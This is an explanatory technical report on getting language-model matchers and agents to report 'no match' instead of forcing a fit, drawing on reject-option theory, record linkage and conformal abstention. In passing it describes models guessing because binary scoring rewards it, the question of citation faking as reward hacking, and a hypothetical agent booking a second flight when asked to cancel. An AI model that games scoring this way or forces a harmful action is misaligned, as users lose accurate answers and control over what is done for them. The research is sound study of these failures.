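# Teaching language model agents to report that nothing matches instead of forcing a fit

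## What a "no match" answer claims and how it can be wrong

Matching means linking items to entries in a fixed list. A hospital coder links a phrase in a patient's notes to a diagnosis code. An auditor links each rule in a regulation to the control, or safeguard, that satisfies it, and a software agent links a user's request to one of the tools it can run. Large language models now do a good deal of this work. Sometimes nothing on the list fits, and the right answer is "no match". Models often pick the nearest entry instead, so the output shows a match that doesn't exist.

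Suppose a company has 200 security requirements and 50 controls, such as encrypted backups or a yearly review of who can log in. One control can meet several requirements. The controls meet 160 of the requirements and leave 40 unmet. A model that always picks a control gets 140 of the 160 right. Its report shows 100% of the requirements covered, but the true figure is 80%. Of its 200 links, 60 are wrong, including 40 for requirements that no control meets.

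| | Right control | Wrong control | "No match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 requirements with a matching control | 140 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 requirements without one | impossible | 40 | 0 |

In a *matching task* like this one, the model links each item to an entry in a given list, the *catalogue*, or to none. A *candidate* is a catalogue entry shown to the model. The bottom row of the table holds the *no-match items*, which have no correct entry in the catalogue. (Researchers in entity linking, which ties names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, label these items NIL.) A *forced fit* links a no-match item to an entry, either from the catalogue or made up by the model. The 20 wrong links in the top row are ordinary mistakes, since the model chose the wrong control when a right one existed. A *false no-match* is an answer that nothing matches when a correct entry exists. This model makes none,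 because it never rejects anything. Its *no-match recall*, the share of no-match items that it reports as having no match, is 0 out of 40.

A test can easily miss all this, because testers often build their test sets from old mappings, which mostly record the links that somebody made (the top row). On those items the model scores 140 out of 160, or 87.5%. Suppose a second model is allowed to answer "no match". On the 160 items that have a match, it gets 140 right, picks a wrong control for 12 and wrongly rejects 8. On the 40 that have none, it correctly reports 30 gaps and forces 10 fits. Its accuracy on items that have a match is also 87.5%, but it makes 22 wrong links instead of 60, and its no-match recall is 75%. A model that rejects everything would get 100% no-match recall, so that score should be reported together with the rate of false no-matches, which for the second model is 8 in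 160, or 5%.

The rival reports 162 of 200 requirements (81%) as covered, close to the true count of 160. This is partly luck, since its ten forced fits and eight false no-matches nearly cancel. An engineer working through its 38 reported gaps would investigate eight requirements that are already covered and miss ten real gaps.

Published recall scores need the same care, because papers can define recall differently. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) put 194 science questions to models twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. They report "abstention recall", which divides the number of correct abstentions by that number plus all wrong answers, including wrong answers to questions where the right option was available. By this measure the rival model scores 30 out of 52, or 58%, while its no-match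 recall is 75%. Wilcox and colleagues point out the difference, but readers comparing recall figures across papers can easily miss it.

### Five answers that look like "no match"

"Nothing matches" is a claim about the catalogue, and somebody could check it by reading all 50 controls. Likewise, in SSSOM, a standard for sharing mappings between vocabularies, the placeholder for a missing entry (*NoTermFound*) should come with the name of the source that lacks the term. Several other answers also leave a blank in a spreadsheet, but they don't claim that the catalogue lacks a match.

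**"I do not know."** Suppose a nurse's note contains an abbreviation that the model cannot interpret. A code for it may well exist, so the honest response is *abstention*, which means declining to give a substantive answer. Abstaining leaves open whether the catalogue has a match. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention methods by Wen, Yao and colleagues, traces abstention to three sources: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates abstention due to missing knowledge by comparing a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*.

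Health data standards distinguish between having no matching option and not knowing the answer. HL7's *NullFlavor*, a set of codes for why a record lacks a value, has "other" for a concept that the required code system does not provide, "unknown" for a value that applies but that nobody knows, and "un-encoded" for text that nobody has yet tried to code. Experiments on language models often make this distinction less carefully. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses two instructions, one for a model that is unsure and one for a list with no correct choice, but both ask for the same word, ABSTAIN. In the Arctic test, the *escape option* (an explicit permitted answer such as "none of the above") is "I abstain from answering". One model chose it for 63% of its answers when the right option was on the list. Whatever the reason for those choices, they should not count as reports that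 the list lacked an answer.

**Refusal on policy grounds.** If a user asks an agent to delete a colleague's files, the agent may have a delete tool that matches the request but decline to use it because the request is harmful. Itai and colleagues pair a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. Only the first calls for refusal, and neither involves a missing entry. The nearest HL7 code is "masked", which is for information that exists but that the sender withholds.

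**Several entries may match equally well.** The requirement "review access every quarter" may fit one control for staff accounts and another for suppliers' accounts. The item may also have two readings, as when somebody asks for the release date of the film *Casino Royale* without giving a year. In these cases, a useful answer lists the candidates or asks a clarifying question. Record linkage, which joins database rows that describe the same person, has long had a third decision besides "link" and "no link" that sends doubtful pairs to a human. Language model agents tend to pick one option without mentioning the others. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which the instructions contained contradictory demands or ambiguous verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it, and no model pointed out the problem.

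A "no match" answer can be wrong when the evidence meets only some of a rule's conditions. Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AspisAI*, a framework for automated compliance checks. Their rule under Article 32 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, requires encryption of stored data, encryption of data in transit, and encryption that reaches at least 95% of its scope. The evidence met the first two conditions, but encryption reached only 85% because one database still awaited an upgrade. The program returns "partial" and names the failed condition, because "match" would hide the shortfall and "no match" would discard the two conditions that were met. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) likewise distinguishes "partially covered" from "not covered" and looks for the missing element, such as a duty that the policy assigns to nobody.

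Whether two provisions match fully or only partly depends on what counts as a match. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, allows five set relations between two provisions: subset, superset, equal, overlapping and unrelated. It compares two nearly identical provisions on managing credentials, one of which says "users" where the other says "individuals". The provisions only overlap when compared word for word, but they are equal in meaning if the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

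A model told only to "match these" must settle such questions itself. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *KCMF*, find at least three readings of "match" in database work alone: compatible data types, related table definitions, or the same real-world concept. They blame this vagueness for both over-matching, where the model stretches an association too far, and under-matching, where its criteria are too strict. A written criterion removes some of the doubt. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) has a model screen test questions for a second correct answer, and its prompt says that a merely related or partly true candidate does not count. A candidate that resembles the item but fails the criterion is a *near-miss candidate*. The choice of criterion also changes the coverage figure. If 15 of the company's 160 matched requirements have only a partial control, true coverage is 80% under a lenient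 criterion and 72.5% under a strict one.

**The search missed the correct entry.** Diagnosis catalogues contain tens of thousands of codes, so most pipelines first run a search and show the model a shortlist. Suppose the search returns ten of the 50 controls and the right one ranks twelfth. The model correctly answers that none of the ten fits, but the gap report then wrongly states that nothing in the catalogue matches. A better model would not prevent this error, because the search left out the right control.

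HL7's *Resource ConceptMap*, a format for mappings between code systems, distinguishes codes that have no target from codes that haven't been given one yet. Its "noMap" flag asserts that no target exists, and a map may not set the flag and list a target for the same code. A code with neither a target nor the flag falls under separate rules for unmapped codes. If a pipeline sets "noMap" whenever its shortlist contains no good match, it records that the whole catalogue has no match when only the shortlist was checked.

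### How a language model arrives at an entry

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the length of a word or less, and gives every possible next token a probability. That allows a simple way of answering multiple-choice questions, which *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared test on Arabic and Islamic culture, sets out step by step. The prompt ends with the options and the word "Answer:". The evaluator computes the log-probability that the model continues with each label, A to D, adding up the tokens if a label has more than one. If option i has the score s_i, the softmax function turns the scores into shares that sum to one:

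P(i) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

The option with the largest share wins.

Rescaling divides each option's probability by the total for the listed options only. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 4%, B 2%, and C and D 1% each, with the other 92% going to continuations that are not labels. After rescaling, A has 50%. That figure only compares A with B, C and D, and it would be the same if all four were wrong. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) scores its 21 models of this kind over the four option tokens alone, which is a standard method for questions that do have an answer. The method forces a fit on every no-match item unless "none" is one of the options.

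A model can also be highly confident in its choice when nothing matches. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists and offered no "none of the above" option. When models still chose an entry, their mean confidence in it was 0.49 to 0.71 for HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.74 to 0.87 for a tool-selection set and a set of human rights cases.

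Providers of closed models often do not expose these probabilities, so evaluators have to read the generated text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks three fixed options for open-weight models and uses generated text for closed ones. A model that writes its answer can at least write "none of these", though whether it does depends on the prompt and its training.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language from a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. *Instruction tuning* continues training on examples of instructions with good responses. In *reinforcement learning from feedback*, the model produces answers, which are scored using human ratings, a second model that predicts such ratings, or an automatic check. Training then shifts the model towards answers that score well.

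The scoring rule therefore matters a great deal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Their argument concerns abstention, but it also applies to matching, with one difference. "No match" always earns zero if every item has a match, but it can earn a point if the test includes items without one and marks "no match" as correct for them.

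Many pipelines also prescribe the form of the answer. With *structured output*, the developer supplies a schema, typically in the data format JSON, that lists the fields and their permitted values. Some systems enforce the schema by blocking any token that would break it. If the field "control" permits only the 50 control names, every valid answer for the company's 40 uncovered requirements is a forced fit, whatever the model would otherwise have written. If the field also permits null, the empty value, the model can report that no control matches.

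Null still needs a definition. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extracting data from documents, distinguishes a field that the model sets to null from one that it leaves out. It counts a value as a hallucination when the correct entry is null, and a missing field as an omission when a value exists. Output in a valid format can still be wrong. In one of the test's document domains, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed.

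*Tool calling* applies the same technique to actions. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in a structured form, and a program runs it. Choosing a tool is a matching task in which the list of tools is the catalogue. If a user wants to cancel a flight and the agent can only search for and book flights, an agent that forces a fit may book a second ticket.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

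Coverage here means only the share of requirements that have a match, as it does in compliance work. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues report 88.5% coverage. Of their 26 requirements, 23 had a counterpart in another standard, and they left the other three unmapped instead of forcing a link.

This report uses separate terms for two meanings of "coverage." In selective prediction, where a system may decline to answer, coverage is the share of items the system answers, called the *answer rate* here. In conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidates instead of a single one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer, called the *inclusion guarantee* here.

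The rival model's reported coverage is 81%, but its answer rate is 100%, because "no match" is a substantive answer about the catalogue. A researcher who logged its 38 "no match" answers as abstentions would put the answer rate at 81% and count the 30 gaps it correctly found as skipped questions.

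## When a rational matcher should reject every candidate

Whether a matcher should pick an entry or reject every candidate depends on how likely each answer is to be right and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the basic rule in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. He gave the classifier a *reject option*, the right to withhold a label at a stated cost. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and a rejection costs d. If the most probable label has probability p, giving that label costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore answer only when 1 − p is no more than d, or

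p ≥ 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the classifier should answer when it is at least 80% sure. It doesn't need exact probabilities to apply this rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at this cost it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The cost can also vary from item to item, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a company could set a lower rejection cost for requirements that carry heavy fines. With four labels, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 25%, so the classifier should always answer if the rejection cost is above 0.75.

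Raising the threshold lowers the error rate and raises the rejection rate. Chow proved that for any given error rate, his rule rejects as few items as possible, provided the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this guarantee fails when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, if a model consistently overestimates the probability that the control "encrypted backups" matches, that control needs a higher threshold than the others.

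### Treating "no match" as an answer

Chow's rejection is a form of abstention, with a fixed loss d whatever the right answer is. "No match" is a claim about the catalogue, so it incurs a loss only when it is wrong. Suppose a forced fit has a loss of 4, because it hides a gap that nobody will then look for, and a false no-match has a loss of 1, for the time an engineer spends on a requirement that some control already meets. Suppose also that either the top candidate is right or nothing in the catalogue matches.

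| | Top candidate is right | Nothing matches |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the top candidate | 0 | 4 |
| Answer "no match" | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the penalty is 4 for a forced fit and 1 for a false "no match". If the top candidate is right with probability p, the expected penalty is 4(1 − p) for accepting it and p for answering "no match". These are equal at p = 0.8, so the matcher should accept only above 0.8. At p = 0.7 the candidate is more likely right than wrong, but the expected penalty is 1.2 for accepting it and 0.7 for rejecting it. For any penalties F for a forced fit and N for a false "no match", the threshold is F/(F + N). It is 0.5 when the penalties are equal, and drops to 0.25 when a missed match is three times as bad as a forced fit, as it might be in a search for drug allergies.

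In the example of the 200 security requirements, the model that never rejects made 40 forced fits, for a total penalty of 160 at these weights. The model allowed to reject made ten forced fits and eight false no-matches, for a total penalty of 48.

A human reviewer adds a third choice. If a review carries a penalty of 0.5 and always finds the right answer, accepting is better than review only when 4(1 − p) is below 0.5, which means p is above 0.875. "No match" is better than review only when p is below 0.5. Cases between those two values of p should go to the reviewer. This range narrows as the review penalty rises and disappears when the penalty reaches 0.8.

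### A share of the list is not a probability of being right

These thresholds need the probability that a candidate is right. A model that scores only the listed entries supplies something else, namely each entry's share of the total for the list. Suppose the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, at most one entry can be right, and the chance that any of them is right is 50%. Each entry's probability is its share multiplied by that chance:

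| | Share of the list | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Top candidate | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Second candidate | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Third candidate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Nothing matches | not listed | 0.50 |

"No match" is now the most probable answer, which the shares alone could not show. With a 50% chance that anything matches, even a candidate with a share of 0.95 has only a 0.475 probability of being the match. For that candidate to pass the threshold of 0.8, the chance that anything matches would have to exceed 84%.

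Older classifiers have the same limitation. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey, describes how a conventional classifier divides all possible inputs among the classes it knows, so even a very strange input is assigned to one of them. Adding "none of the above" to the list gives that outcome its own score, although a language model may not score it accurately.

The chance that anything matches depends partly on the *base rate*, here the share of no-match items among all the items. Suppose a checking program reports a strong resemblance for 90% of requirements that have a matching control and for 10% of those that have none, and suppose the control it picks is the right one whenever a right one exists. When the program reports a strong resemblance, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the control really matches:

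| Share of no-match items | Probability that the control matches | Decision at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.97 | accept |
| 50% | 0.90 | accept |
| 80% | 0.69 | "no match" |

A matcher should switch from accepting a candidate to rejecting them all when no-match items make up about 69% of the total. Suppose a company tunes its matcher on a mature set of controls, then applies it to a new regulation for which it has built few controls. It should expect too many forced fits, even if the checking program works as well as before. Test sets made from old mappings are the extreme case, since almost every resemblance in them, strong or weak, is a true match.

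### Two close candidates, or none that is close

A matcher can be unsure because two entries both fit well or because no entry fits. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls rejection in the first case *ambiguity rejection* and in the second *novelty rejection*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines an input as ambiguous when it lies in a region where the label is uncertain, and as novel when it lies where there was little or no training data.

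Converting match scores into shares with the softmax function hides the difference between a requirement that several controls fit equally well and one that no control fits. In a catalogue of two controls, for example, both might score 6 for the requirement "review access every quarter" and 1 for "visitors must wear badges". Each pair of scores becomes shares of 0.5 and 0.5, because softmax keeps only the differences between scores. Yet somebody needs to choose between two plausible controls for the access requirement, while the badge requirement belongs in the gap report.

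If a matcher must answer "no match" both when nothing fits and when several candidates might, minimising its expected penalty can lead it to give an answer that is certain to be wrong. Suppose an item definitely has a match, two candidates are each 50% likely to be it, a wrong link carries a penalty of 4, and a wrong "no match" carries a penalty of 1. Picking either candidate has an expected penalty of 2, so the matcher answers "no match". If it can also send both candidates to a person for a penalty of 0.5, that becomes the best choice. A matcher therefore needs a separate answer for "several may fit", or its gap reports will fill up with ambiguous items.

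Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, since it assumes that the list of classes is complete. The theory of novelty is *open-set recognition*, which studies classifiers that may meet classes absent from their training. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) credits the first formal version to Walter Scheirer and colleagues, who published it in 2013. They define *open space* as the region far from any training example and measure how much of it a classifier claims. If f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns a known class and 0 elsewhere, the *open space risk* is

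R_O(f) = (amount of open space where f = 1) / (amount of all space where f = 1)

Suppose the training examples of one class lie between 0 and 10 on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. If a classifier assigns the whole scale to this class, 90 of the 100 units are open space, so its open space risk is 90/100, or 0.9. If it stops at 12, the risk falls to 2/12, or 0.17. If it stops at 8, the risk is zero, but the classifier rejects genuine members between 8 and 10. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise open space risk plus training error, R_O(f) + λR_ε(f), where λ sets how much the training error counts.

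An ordinary linear classifier draws one plane and assigns everything on one side of it to the class. Scheirer and colleagues' first method, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second, parallel plane and accepts only inputs that fall between the two. The slab between the planes still extends infinitely in the other directions, so some open space risk remains, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) notes. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adds a more basic difficulty, which is that the risk is hard to quantify because nobody has examples of the unknown classes during training.

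The theory applies only partly to language models. A catalogue usually gives each entry a name and description but no training examples, so "far from every entry" has to mean a low score on some measure of similarity. Such a measure can catch the visitor badges but is much less useful against near-miss candidates. A control with yearly access reviews is very similar to a requirement for quarterly reviews but does not meet it, so the matcher has to check the criterion itself to reject that control.

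### Record linkage and the undecided zone

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave the earliest full treatment of matching that allows a pair to be left undecided. To find records in two files that describe the same person, the method compares a pair of records field by field and notes the pattern of agreements and disagreements, γ. The ratio m(γ)/u(γ) measures how strongly the pattern favours a match, where m(γ) is the probability of seeing the pattern if the records belong to the same person and u(γ) is the probability of seeing it if they don't.

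Suppose two records agree on surname, which happens in 90% of true pairs and 1% of false ones, a ratio of 90. They also agree on birth year (95% against 2%, a ratio of 47.5) but disagree on city (20% against 90%, a ratio of about 0.22). If errors in one field are independent of errors in another, the ratios multiply, and the product is 950. Fellegi and Sunter equivalently add the logarithms of the ratios. Agreement on a rare surname raises the result more than agreement on a common one, and a missing field does not change it.

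Two thresholds on this ratio divide the pairs:

- **Link**, if the ratio is at or above the upper threshold.
- **Possible link**, if it lies between the thresholds. A clerk then examines the pair.
- **Non-link**, if it is at or below the lower threshold.

The user first chooses two tolerable error rates: μ, the chance of linking a pair that doesn't match, and λ, the chance of rejecting a pair that does. Fellegi and Sunter prove that their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided of any rule that keeps to these rates. They wanted few undecided pairs because manual checks were expensive, and they doubted the usefulness of any linkage that left many. Users who accept higher error rates can eliminate undecided pairs altogether. Later researchers often wanted to do this, and *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) describes unclassified pairs as often undesirable.

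Neither error rate accounts for the base rate, the share of pairs that are true matches. Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion pairs, and if each person appears once per file, at most 100,000 of those pairs can be true matches. Even with μ at one in 10,000, the procedure could produce about a million false links. The example's ratio of 950 gives a match probability of about 91% when one pair in 100 is a true match, but less than 1% when one in 100,000 is. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) finds the method easier to interpret through such probabilities than through its original error rates. In practice, people compare only records that share some feature, such as a postcode. This *blocking* raises the base rate, but it can also prevent two records of the same person from being compared, just as a search can leave the right control off a shortlist.

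The size of the catalogue matters for the same reason. Suppose a matcher tests a requirement against each of the 50 controls separately and wrongly links 1% of non-matching pairs. If the errors are independent, a requirement that no control meets has a 39% chance of at least one false link (1 − 0.99^50). About 16 of the company's 40 uncovered requirements would therefore appear covered. To reduce that chance to 1%, the matcher could wrongly link only about one in 5,000 non-matching pairs.

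A pairwise method can also conclude only indirectly that an item has no match, by classifying every one of its pairs as a non-link. If some are possible links, the item is undecided, and a gap report should not list it as a confirmed gap. The theorem alone does not determine good thresholds. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls choosing them a subjective process in which people review pairs by hand or compare link quality at different settings. Conformal prediction can replace some of that judgement by setting a threshold from labelled examples.

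### How exam-style scoring rewards a guess

Penalties like these also shape models before deployment, through the tests developers use to choose and train them. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test grades answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", the test-taker's best guess is expected to score at least as well as abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

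Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error and to state the threshold t in the question. An answer given with confidence c then has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) At 60% confidence an answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that awarding t points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. This is again Chow's rule, with a rejection cost of d = 1 − t.

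Suppose either the top candidate is right or nothing matches. If a test scores plain accuracy and gives credit for a correct "no match", a model scores best by accepting the candidate when the probability that it is right is above 0.5. For a company that loses four times as much from a forced fit as from a missed match, the threshold should be 0.8. Between those two values, the test rewards links that the company would want the model to reject.

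To test the effect of the scoring rule, the 2026 study had each of four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this method lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per error, the method raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The experiment shows which scoring rule favours a more cautious system, but because it involved no training, it doesn't show that models trained under the new rule become more cautious.

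*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation. It argues that a language model must always generate a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to produce it. This is a weak objection to rejecting candidates, because "no match" is also a continuation, and models can and do write it. The harder question is whether they write it for the right items. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more modest criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two experimentally. Either could lead to a forced fit, since the model may not detect that the control falls short, or it may have learned that an empty answer gets no reward.

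Models also do not reliably apply a threshold stated in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so a high abstention rate can be a response to the wording alone. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it.

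Results for larger models are mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points per error. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. The four leading models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more when its confidence was lower and when the instructed threshold was higher, but its behavior changed gradually rather than at the sharp cutoff the rule calls for.

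A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues did this using each model's stated confidence, and on the hardest question set the average scores of all ten models improved at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Because the stated confidence was too high, all ten still scored below the zero that a model earns by never answering. Correcting the confidence first helps, but the correction may not transfer. Moon fitted a correction on trivia questions and applied it to a second set of factual questions, where at a threshold of 0.75 it did worse than abstaining every time.

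With an outside threshold, developers can also keep accuracy as the training target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained models only to answer correctly, then withheld answers to which a separate estimator assigned low confidence. At the same answer rate, the average error rate among the answers was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train the model to abstain. The comparison would be unfair if the answer rates differed. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, but the second might do just as well on its most confident 5%.

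For a matcher, the estimator would also need training on items that have no match. Zhang and colleagues used factual questions that have answers, so low confidence there means the model probably got the answer wrong. In a catalogue, low confidence could mean either that no control matches or that the model picked the wrong control when the right one was further down the list. In the second case, a program that recorded every withheld answer as "no match" would report a gap that doesn't exist.

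## Setting the rejection threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold such as 0.8 works as intended only if the matcher's probabilities are accurate, and a language model's often are not. *Conformal prediction* avoids this problem by setting the threshold from a *calibration set*, a group of examples with known answers that must be separate from the data used to train the matcher. Each example gets a *score*, which can be any number that tends to be higher for better matches. The threshold is a *quantile* of these scores, the value below which a chosen share of them falls.

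Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the method's guarantee holds for any model and for calibration sets of any size, although a bad model makes the output less useful. The guarantee assumes only that the new item and the calibration items are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, and it can fail if they are not. The assumption holds if a company draws all the items at random from the same pool of requirements, but generally fails if the calibration items come from a banking regulation and the new ones from a medical one.

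### A threshold from 99 examples

Suppose experts have confirmed that 99 requirements have no matching control. The matcher scores all 50 controls against each requirement and records the best score. The company sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th, say 0.82. From then on, the matcher links a requirement only if its best score is above 0.82.

A new no-match requirement brings the number of scores to 100. If the items are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99 only if its rank, counting from the smallest, is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. Ties can only lower that probability. The chance of a forced fit is therefore at most 5%, and the company doesn't need to know what a score of 0.82 means to get this guarantee.

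For n calibration items and a tolerated rate α, the threshold is the score with rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 18 items and a 5% rate, the rank is 19 but there are only 18 scores, so the matcher has to reject everything. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 no-match items, and a 1% guarantee at least 99.

Recording the best of 50 scores also accounts for the number of comparisons, because the 5% applies to the whole requirement rather than to each pair.

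The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for one particular set of 99 items can be higher. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the size of the calibration set determines how much the achieved rate varies from one set to another. If the items are independent draws and no scores tie, a threshold set with 99 items has a true forced-fit rate between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten. With 999 items, the range narrows to about 3.9% to 6.2%.

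### Missed matches need a separate measurement

None of the 99 requirements has a matching control, so the guarantee does not limit how often the matcher wrongly reports no match. Even a matcher that assigned scores at random would meet it. That matcher would link about 5% of all requirements, whether or not they had a control, and reject about 152 of the 160 that did. A matcher with better scores would reject fewer of those, but measuring how many requires a test on items that have a match.

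The company can use the same method to limit this error. It takes 99 requirements with a known control, records the score of the right control for each, and finds the 5th smallest score, say 0.55. For a new requirement that has a match, the right control has at most a 5% chance of scoring below 0.55. If the matcher answers "no match" only when every control scores below 0.55, it wrongly rejects at most 5% of such requirements on average.

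| Best score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 0.82 | Link |
| 0.55 to 0.82 | A person decides |
| Below 0.55 | "No match" |

This is close to Fellegi and Sunter's scheme for record linkage, which leaves a middle range of scores undecided. The more the scores of the two kinds of requirement overlap, the more work the reviewer gets.

The second threshold can also account for search failures. If the search leaves the right control off the shortlist, the company should record that control's score as zero. If this happens for five or more of the 99 requirements, the threshold drops to zero and the matcher can never answer "no match". This is correct because a search that misses 5% of the right controls cannot support a claim that the catalogue lacks a match.

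Neither threshold limits how often the agent links a requirement to the wrong control when the right one exists. The method also doesn't determine α, which depends on how serious each kind of error is, as in Chow's rule.

### Conformal abstention

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other kinds of loss, such as the share of a requirement's controls that the matcher missed. The loss must have an upper limit, taken here as 1, and a stricter threshold must never increase it. If L(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration items at threshold λ, the rule picks the lowest λ for which

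(n × L(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the new item as an error, which is the worst case. With 99 items and α = 0.05, the rule allows four errors, and four of the 99 no-match requirements scored above 0.82. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve on any valid rule of this type, though it still assumes exchangeable data.

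Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used risk control to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model, Gemini Pro, answers a question once at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the most probable token. It then gives ten more answers at a temperature of 0.9, which adds randomness.
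2. The same model judges how many of the ten agree with the first answer. This *match count* is the score. A cheaper version, the *expected match count*, asks for the number in a single prompt and averages over the probabilities that the model gives to each possible reply.
3. The system gives the first answer if the score reaches the threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention.
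4. Risk control sets λ from questions with known answers.

Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss, as the method requires. The method guarantees that the probability of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over calibration sets.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place. They compared the two agreement scores with a simpler one, the log-probability of the answer. With the largest calibration sets (800 and 3,200 questions), the results were:

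| Test and bound | Score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% |
| | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% |
| | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% |
| | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% |
| | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% |
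| | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| | Log-probability | 14.3% | 37.1% |

Every row meets its bound, but in one row the model never answers. The match count has only 11 possible values, and on TriviaQA too many answers were wrong even when all ten samples agreed, so the only threshold that met the 10% bound was one that no answer could reach. On the longer answers of Temporal Sequences, agreement was clearly the better score because log-probability needed many more abstentions to meet the same bound.

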